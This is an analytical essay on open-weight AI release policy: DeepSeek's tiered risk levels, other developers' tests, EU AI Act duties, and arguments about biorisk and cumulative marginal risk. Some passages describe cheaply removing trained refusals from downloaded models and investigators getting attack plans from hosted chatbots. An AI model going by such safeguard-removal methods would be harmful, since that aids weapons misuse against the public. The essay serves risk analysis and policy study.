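These safeguards are difficult to get past. Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them. That strategy requires control over the computers that run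 the model, which the developer of an open-weight model gives up.

### DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights

DeepSeek had reportedly assessed the extreme risks of its models by September 2025 but published no results (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). On December 3, 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing such risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy has been described as China's first of its kind designed for open-weight models.

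It is unclear whether the policy is in force. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, and the details come partly from copies readers had saved. DeepSeek may have removed it because it changed its mind, or only to correct the text.

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to publish the weights. Approval for hosted use does not cover publishing the weights, because the service's safeguards stay on DeepSeek's computers. For every model it may publish, DeepSeek therefore runs tests without those safeguards (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

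In each area, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release reduce the risk enough. A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so poses a different risk from one that has both the ability and the tendency. For biological misuse, tendency matters less once the weights are public, because the person who runs the model can retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

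DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, and assigns it a level in each area:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, risk reduction, tests without service safeguards, committee approval |
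| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, committee approval |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that a model gets a separate level in each area and no overall ranking. This keeps a mediocre average from hiding an exceptional ability to help with biological weapons.

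A red line marks risk that DeepSeek considers intolerable, whatever other models can do. The levels only determine how closely the company examines a model, while the red-line analysis is meant to determine whether the model is too dangerous to publish. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework has five red lines across the four areas and defines them by the setting in which people use the model, who poses the threat, and what the model enables them to do. For example, if a red line concerned help for people without training, a model could help a trained chemist without crossing it.

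At L2, DeepSeek must also take measures to reduce the risk, preferably ones that still work after release, and consider releasing the model in stages. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much the release adds to existing risk, and how much it adds to the combined effect of many releases. The last item responds to a problem OpenAI's researchers raised about gpt-oss, that a series of small steps can add up to a large one.

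At L3, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if the analysis shows that the remaining risk is below the red line by a sufficient margin. It must document this margin internally, but it does not commit to publishing the full analysis. ChinaTechNews also reports that the company relies on expert judgment and sets no fixed numerical limits, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions about the same model, and outsiders would have little basis for judging which was right.

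DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 or L3. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the staff who evaluate models to be independent of those who manage releases, which should protect the test results from pressure. But the committee that acts on the results consists of employees, some from teams that want to release products, and it can approve a release without any outsider's agreement.

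If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek does not release the model. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three possible responses: pausing the release, substituting another version, or removing the dangerous ability. After releasing a model, DeepSeek can only watch for reports of problems and apply what it learns to later models.

The policy also relies on licence terms that cover the dangers it identifies, but DeepSeek usually releases its models under the MIT licence, which allows use for any purpose. DeepSeek would have to add restrictions or change the licence, and even then the terms would mainly deter people who respect licences.

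### The levels applied to an invented model

Suppose DeepSeek wants to release a model called M, and one score out of 100 could summarise its ability in each area. The policy has no such scores, so these numbers are invented.

| Risk area | Model M | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 58 | 64 | 85 | L1 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 71 | 68 | 80 | L2 |
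| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 55 | 62 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 47 | 60 | L1 |

M's weights need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval because M is better at chemistry and biology than any open-weight model. DeepSeek would treat M as an ordinary release if it looked only at averages, since M averages 55 and the best open-weight model averages 58.5. While the weights are under review, DeepSeek could approve M for its website, with filters for dangerous questions.

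The committee might approve the release of the weights, or ask the developers to remove some of M's knowledge of biology and test it again. If M scored 82 in chemistry and biology, it would be at L3. DeepSeek could still sell hosted access at that level, but could publish the weights only if its experts documented a sufficient safety margin.

If another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 75 just before M's release, M drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though it still scores 71 and its capability in biology hasn't changed.

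The real V4 Pro would probably also have been at L1, since Concordia rated its dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight model in every area. The levels depend on capabilities, so the model's weak safeguards would not have moved it to L2. DeepSeek would have seen that weakness in its ordinary assessment, where it has more freedom to decide how to respond.

### What other developers publish

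DeepSeek's policy covers only its own models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose open-weight models have formidable abilities. American and European companies publish weights too, and their reasons for considering a release safe differ:

| Developer and model | Tests for dangerous knowledge or ability | Main reason for publishing |
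|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Tests of a version altered to be as dangerous as possible | Below High, and little more capable in biology than open rivals |
| Google, Gemma 3 | Multiple-choice questions on science relevant to weapons | Low knowledge of the subject |
| Meta, CWM | Benchmarks that included WMDP-Bio | No added extreme risk compared with models already available |
| DeepSeek, future models | Tests without service safeguards in four areas | L1, or further conditions at L2 and L3 |

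Google's reason concerns the model itself. If Gemma 3 knows little about weapons, it would be fairly safe even if no other open-weight model existed. Meta's reason for CWM depends on what other companies have already released, as does DeepSeek's L1. OpenAI used both kinds of argument and was the only one of the four to test a version it had deliberately made more dangerous. Gemma 3's low score, from March 2025, doesn't mean a later Gemma would also score low.

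Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 also set an absolute limit, under which Meta would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic attack unless safeguards first reduced the risk. For an open-weight model, those safeguards would have to keep working after download, which makes the condition hard to meet.

Developers disclose less about the data they remove. OpenAI gave a few details for gpt-oss, such as its reduced use of several biology datasets. DeepSeek has described its filtering only in general terms, both in the new policy and in earlier statements collected in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that few developers of open-weight models share their training data. Outsiders therefore usually cannot inspect a filter and have to test the finished model to see whether the filter worked.

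观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced they would reduce their most advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of publishing weights. Thoroughly removing an ability can protect a downloaded model far better than training it to refuse. But the announcements concern cyberattacks, and making a model worse at hacking may leave its knowledge of biology intact.

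Z.ai plans to limit the most sensitive functions of GLM-5.3 to approved partners, which resembles Anthropic's vetting for Mythos, but the limits can cover only the hosted version. For several Chinese models, some of the most detailed public evidence on safety comes from outside testers, such as CAISI for GLM-5.2 and the British and American institutes for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Both assessments came after the developers had announced or released the models, too late for the results to influence the design.

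### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It does not ban open weights or require a licence to publish them. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source.

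The exemption ends if a model has "systemic risk", which means its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Whether or not the weights are public, its developer must then also evaluate the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027.

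The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A common estimate of the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 7% of the threshold. With the same amount of text, a model would need about 111 billion parameters to reach it.

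Distillation adds little to this total. The Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, but writing a token takes only about two operations per parameter. A teacher with 200 billion parameters that wrote 10 billion tokens for the student would add 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. A small distilled model can therefore learn a lot from a dangerous teacher and stay far below 10²⁵. The European Commission can classify such a model as having systemic risk because of its abilities, but it first has to notice the model.

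A voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to write a risk framework, evaluate models with systemic risk (usually with independent outside evaluators as well), and send the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on sale. They must always consider four kinds of risk, which closely match the four areas in DeepSeek's policy.

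The code's important provision for open weights requires safeguards to withstand pressure such as jailbreaks and further training, given how the developer releases the model. A filter on the developer's own computers could meet this requirement for a hosted model but wouldn't protect downloaded weights. The code doesn't specify how much further training a safeguard must survive, so people could disagree about whether any current open-weight model complies.

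Developers can do less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, which usually favors smaller versions, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. Anthropic's argument about Haiku 5.5 and CB-2 has a similar structure. A company that published a small model's weights could not easily rely on tests of a hosted flagship, because publishing the weights removes the safeguards built into the hosted service.

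The code also excuses developers from protecting a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. A safety framework published by METR (2025) contains the same exemption. A thief would gain little from stealing a model that is weaker than a free one, so the rule saves effort without adding much risk. Under this rule, each stronger open-weight release reduces the number of hosted models that developers have to protect.

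OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral were among the first companies to sign, in August 2025. Meta declined, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. According to ChinaTechNews, European organisations may have to test DeepSeek's weights themselves before using them for high-risk purposes, since DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis.

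### Which safeguards survive download

| Safeguard | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Survives, although further training can restore the missing knowledge and a search engine can supply some of it |
| Trained refusals | Survive at first, but the user can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Do not survive, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
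| Passing dangerous requests to a weaker model | Does not survive |
| Identity checks and vetted access | Do not survive |
| Monitoring, stored records and bans | Do not survive |
| Licence terms | Still apply, but are difficult to enforce against private users |
| Model cards and published test results | Remain useful to companies that host the model, but block nothing |

Companies that host an open-weight model can restore several of these protections for their own customers. DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card with each release, which could help these companies. The card must list the risk areas tested, summarise the results and explain why DeepSeek considered the release acceptable. If the card shows that a model is strong in biology, a host can add a biology filter.

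A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can stage the release by first offering the model as a hosted service, with a service's safeguards, for a few months. During that time it can study how people try to misuse the model, and retrain or withhold it if the results are worse than expected. The developer gives up some of the speed and openness that attract users to open-weight models. A staged release also can't show what people would do with a private copy, since those who most want to avoid monitoring may wait for the weights.

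## Arguments and estimates: does one more release add risk?

A company about to publish a model can often point to several downloadable models of about the same ability. Anyone planning a biological attack could already use one of those, so one more seems to add little. OpenAI reasoned partly in this way about gpt-oss, as did Meta about CWM. Even if the argument is correct for each release, a series of releases can still become dangerous.

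### The case for one more release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and found that past studies mostly did not measure this risk. They also found that researchers had disagreed partly because they were analysing different parts of the problem. This lack of evidence does not establish that the marginal risk in biology is low.

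For a single release, the argument is sound if existing models match the new one in hazardous biology as well as general ability, and if publishing it does not change what other developers do. A developer can test the first condition, but the second is doubtful. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies, warns that one company lowering its precautions could lead many others to lower theirs at the same time. It also points out that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has done so would still add to these harms.

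### A baseline that rises with each release

Each published model also becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open-weight model gives a novice 2 percentage points of uplift over the internet alone, and society considers 10 points intolerable. Developers may publish a new model if it adds no more than 1 point to the best one already available. After ten releases, each adding 0.9 points, the uplift is 11 points, even though every release followed the rule.

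| Release | Uplift over the internet alone | Added to the best existing model | Relative test (at most 1 point) | Fixed line (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.9 | 0.9 | Passes | Below |
| 5th | 6.5 | 0.9 | Passes | Below |
| 8th | 9.2 | 0.9 | Passes | Below |
| 9th | 10.1 | 0.9 | Passes | Above |
| 10th | 11.0 | 0.9 | Passes | Above |

Every model passes, and the ninth crosses the line. In general, if the starting level is $u_0$, each release adds $\delta$ and the line is at $L$, the first release to cross it is the first whose number $n$ satisfies

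$$n > \frac{L - u_0}{\delta}$$

Here that is 8/0.9, or about 8.9. A stricter test only delays crossing the line. If each model added the maximum allowed, a tenth of a point, the 81st release would cross it.

Several groups have made this objection in print. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it a "boiling frog" scenario, and GovAI uses the same image. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes of "risk creep". OpenAI researchers raised the problem when they assessed gpt-oss. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two comparisons that companies often blur. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The ninth model in the table gives 10.1 points of uplift against the pre-AI baseline and 0.9 against the post-AI baseline. The paper's review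 of developers' safety policies found that they are inconsistent about which baseline they mean, so a reader who sees only "low marginal risk" cannot tell which one a company used.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises one developer's release test as a "moving target" that the company sets itself without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A careful developer's release can therefore raise the baseline for developers who test less.

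### What a fixed limit would repair

A fixed limit on the total uplift would have stopped the ninth release. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends first setting a stable level of tolerable risk, then comparing marginal risk with it. DeepSeek tries to set such a limit with its red lines, which it uses alongside levels that move with the market.

The limit has to apply to what people can turn a model into. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the ability a well-resourced user could bring out through further training. An open-weight model would then reach a danger threshold with less ability at release than a hosted model would. If further training could add 1 point to any model in the table, the eighth release, at 9.2, would already be over the limit.

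Measuring total uplift is much harder than comparing two models' exam scores. The results of the largest laboratory trial were consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a doubling of success, so a developer near the limit would often not know whether its model was over it. A fixed limit also applies only to developers who accept it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a company with a static standard could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and considers the choice of baseline an open question.

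The limit is much less useful once a public model has exceeded it. If an 11-point model is already public, banning a new 10.5-point model would give up its benefits and protect almost nobody, so it is right to judge the new model by the risk it adds to what is already available. The first model to cross the limit is therefore by far the most important to stop, because its release is irreversible and weakens the case for stopping the next.

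### An estimate in lives

Few people have published a number for the possible harm. In 2025, one writer estimated that open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 more deaths a year than if only well-protected hosted models had that ability. The estimate came soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave significant help with such weapons. The figure is an average over possible futures, most of which contain no man-made pandemic in a given year, while a few contain one that kills millions.

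The main calculation multiplies the increase in the yearly chance of a severe pandemic, $\Delta p$, by the number of people it would kill, $D$:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = \Delta p \times D$$

The writer uses COVID-19, with about 30 million deaths, as a guide to $D$, and thinks $\Delta p$ would be somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 deaths. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much deadlier than COVID-19. So even if the stated inputs are right, they determine the answer only to within a factor of about three.

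The least certain input is the number of people who want to start a pandemic and are at least slightly competent. The writer also allows for the possibility that a few widely reported incidents might inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States. One reader thought 0.1 points was too low. Another observed that terrorists already ignore many cheap ways to do great damage, which suggests that few of them are trying to kill as many people as possible. The writer agreed that the small number of potential attackers reduces the risk substantially.

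Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) explain that all such numbers are fragile because analysts cannot assign a probability to a disaster nobody has thought of, and tend to infer future risks from past experience. They propose that one group write and refine catastrophic scenarios while another estimates the likelihood and damage of each, as an insurer would. This would at least show the separate assumptions behind a single figure like 100,000.

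At $1 million to $10 million per life, the estimated deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The writer doubts that open weights bring economic benefits on that scale, but still concludes that these releases would probably do more good than harm, because they let people outside the companies study how to prevent what the writer sees as a larger danger: much more powerful AI systems escaping human control. The releases may also make the public more aware of that danger.

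That conclusion depends on how large the later danger is. The writer gives AI takeover a chance of roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. On that estimate, a year of open weights that caused 100,000 deaths would still save lives overall if it reduced the danger by more than one part in 16,000. For someone who expects AI to kill 8 million people, the reduction would have to be more than one part in 80. Open weights could also increase the danger, because outsiders may use them to advance AI's abilities. The writer considers the benefit too uncertain to campaign for such releases, and expects open weights to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research.

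The estimate also implies that delay has value. If no such model were public, and one developer held its model back but a rival published an equal one four months later, the delay would prevent about 33,000 expected deaths on the writer's figure. A company may be right that someone else will soon publish an equivalent model, but its own release would still add some risk.

### Whether small models deserve a separate decision

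One reply to the estimate was that safety researchers had barely used the full-sized DeepSeek R1 and V3, and had worked mainly with small models, such as an 8-billion-parameter student of R1 and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. If so, publishing small models provides most of the research benefit. Small models also become dangerous later than the largest ones. Developers would lose less by filtering biology out of them, because many are meant for mathematics or code, and customers who want the best model choose a large one anyway.

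The published experiments on distillation and filtering partly support this reply, since the models trained in them were all small. But researchers also use models with 70 billion parameters, and better software may let them use larger ones. Some questions also require a large model. OpenAI, for example, could not have learned the worst that gpt-oss-120b could do by altering a small model.

Small models may also not stay harmless for long. They tend to catch up with older flagships within about a year, and OpenAI has already rated even GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology. It is reasonable to decide on small models separately, but each one needs its own biology test, because approval of one generation is little evidence that the next is safe. A small model that crossed a danger threshold would be worse in one respect than an equally capable large one, because far more people could run it privately.

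### An early warning and an early doubt

The argument about future releases began with much weaker models. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to spend one to three hours finding out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The participants, who ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, used the public version of Meta's Llama-2-70B and a version that other developers had altered to remove its refusals. The public version rejected almost all openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer. Nobody obtained all the necessary information, though one person came very close.

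Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however strong the built-in safeguards. Their experiment best supports the claim about safeguards, since altering the model cost about $200, while training it from scratch would have cost an outsider millions. The experiment did not measure how much the model helped beyond the internet, because participants could also search the web and there was no comparison group with only the internet.

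Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed this and similar concerns and found the evidence immature and often speculative. No study that included a group with only internet access had shown a statistically significant advantage for people with models. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three of the four studies they compared. They concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk, and asked researchers to examine the whole chain from intention to attack, including materials, skills and laboratories. Some of the team worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop models, but their criticisms concern published study designs that anyone can check.

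Later evidence has confirmed the 2023 warning about refusals. OpenAI removed them from gpt-oss with little or no loss of ability. There is less support for the claim that access to information leads to weapons. Novices in the Active Site trial had far better models than Llama 2, but they did not complete the core laboratory tasks more often than the control group. Data filtering, though reversible, also weakens the claim that no built-in protection can help.

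Peppin and colleagues' reassurance about information and planning is much less convincing now. They limited their conclusion to the models then available, and trials of newer models have since found large gains on written biology questions. Anthropic's 2025 trial also found a large gain in planning. Peppin and colleagues' advice to study the whole chain is still sound, because laboratory results differed so much from exam results.

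Both papers cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the skills to make a virus of this kind. Gopal and colleagues cite it to show that the ability is already widespread, and Peppin and colleagues to show that it is rare. The danger depends on how many of those people want to use their skills for an attack. If one in a million did, the group would contain 0.03 attackers on average. If AI enlarged the group to 3 million, it would contain three. The danger would grow a hundredfold even if no one became more skilled than today's experts.

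### How a first attack might come about

The evidence is mixed on how many terrorists would try to use AI for an attack. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* argues that terrorists have preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. This is a reason to expect few attempts with anything as difficult as a pandemic virus. But a free chatbot is also easy to adapt. For *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who said that the group had begun using AI years earlier. An armed group that uses AI in ordinary fighting may have no interest in biological weapons, but such use makes it hard to argue that terrorists will ignore the technology.

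Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Kennedy School published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that a failure has happened and work back to the decisions that allowed it. The authors use current evidence to examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They also present two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong. This method can identify mistakes worth preventing, but the plausibility of a scenario is not evidence that an attack is likely.

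The study counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), the study's co-author Stephen Casper said that such an attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed frontier model or an open-weight model. Casper had also helped write the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues, so the two works do not come from opposing sides.

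This prediction mainly rules out one source, a hosted frontier model with strong safeguards. It does not rank the other two, so an attack using either a poorly protected hosted model or a downloaded one would confirm it. Hosted models also offer opportunities to attackers. Juelich cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The definition also includes cyberattacks, so the prediction could come true without any deaths or any evidence about biological weapons.

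### Protection outside the model

An attacker with excellent advice still needs biological material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check the customer's identity. This screening works no matter which model the attacker used, even if it was a private copy that no developer can recall.

The value of screening DNA orders depends on how many attacks would need ordered DNA and how many of those orders the companies would stop. To take invented figures, if three quarters of attempts needed ordered DNA and screening stopped 80% of those, it would prevent 60% of all attempts, and so 60,000 of the estimated 100,000 deaths a year. Withholding one more model that matches those already public would save far fewer lives. The source of that estimate therefore favours much stricter screening, and holds that a company publishing such a model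 should at least campaign for it and filter virology out of the training data.

Screening DNA orders protects well only if nearly all suppliers take part, and it does not stop attacks that need no ordered DNA. It is also not fully independent of AI, since Gopal and colleagues report that the altered Llama 2 offered some participants advice on evading it. Controls on dangerous samples and laboratories, and faster vaccine development, would cover some of what screening misses.

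The *International AI Safety Report* points out that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the table of ten releases, defences that took 3 points off every row would bring the tenth model back below the line, to 8.0. If risk kept rising by 0.9 points per release, the thirteenth model would cross it again. Outside protections therefore delay the crossing, but they have to keep improving for as long as the models do to prevent it.

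### What open release gives in return

The benefits of open weights come from the same properties that make misuse hard to stop. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending private data to the developer. People can adapt the model to a language that the developer neglected, or decide for themselves what it should refuse. Scientists can keep the weights and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire the models they host. But some research, such as finding out how a model acquired a bias, also requires the training data, which developers seldom publish.

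*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, also reports that open models typically cost less than closed ones. It cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Safeguards on a hosted model cannot provide that benefit, because the provider still controls the model.

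Supporters also argue that openness improves safety, because more people can examine a model and find its weaknesses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges this argument but maintains that open-weight models favour attackers and cannot be recalled. Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the subject. When researchers find a flaw in software, the software's owner can often fix it within days. Vaccines against COVID-19 took more than a year to develop and distribute, so shared knowledge of a biological threat helps defenders much more slowly.

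The benefits of a release, like its risks, should be judged by what it adds to the models already public. If ten comparable models are public, an eleventh adds little risk, but most of its users could have used one of the ten instead. A developer that cites existing models to show that its release is safe should not then claim the full value of open AI as the benefit. The eleventh model may still lower prices or serve a neglected language, and those are the gains to weigh against its small added risk.

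Some benefits are available without publishing weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) urges developers of the most capable models to consider less risky ways of achieving the same aims, such as giving outside safety researchers deeper access to hosted models. The writer who estimated casualties agrees that this access would make open weights much less valuable for safety research, but it would not help a hospital that needs to keep its data on site.

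Another compromise is to publish models only after newer ones have surpassed them. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* concedes that a frontier model may bring unfamiliar risks, while those of older models are increasingly well understood. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. Requiring developers to demonstrate safety is safer than waiting for newer models, because a known risk can still be large and a dangerous model remains just as capable after it has been surpassed.
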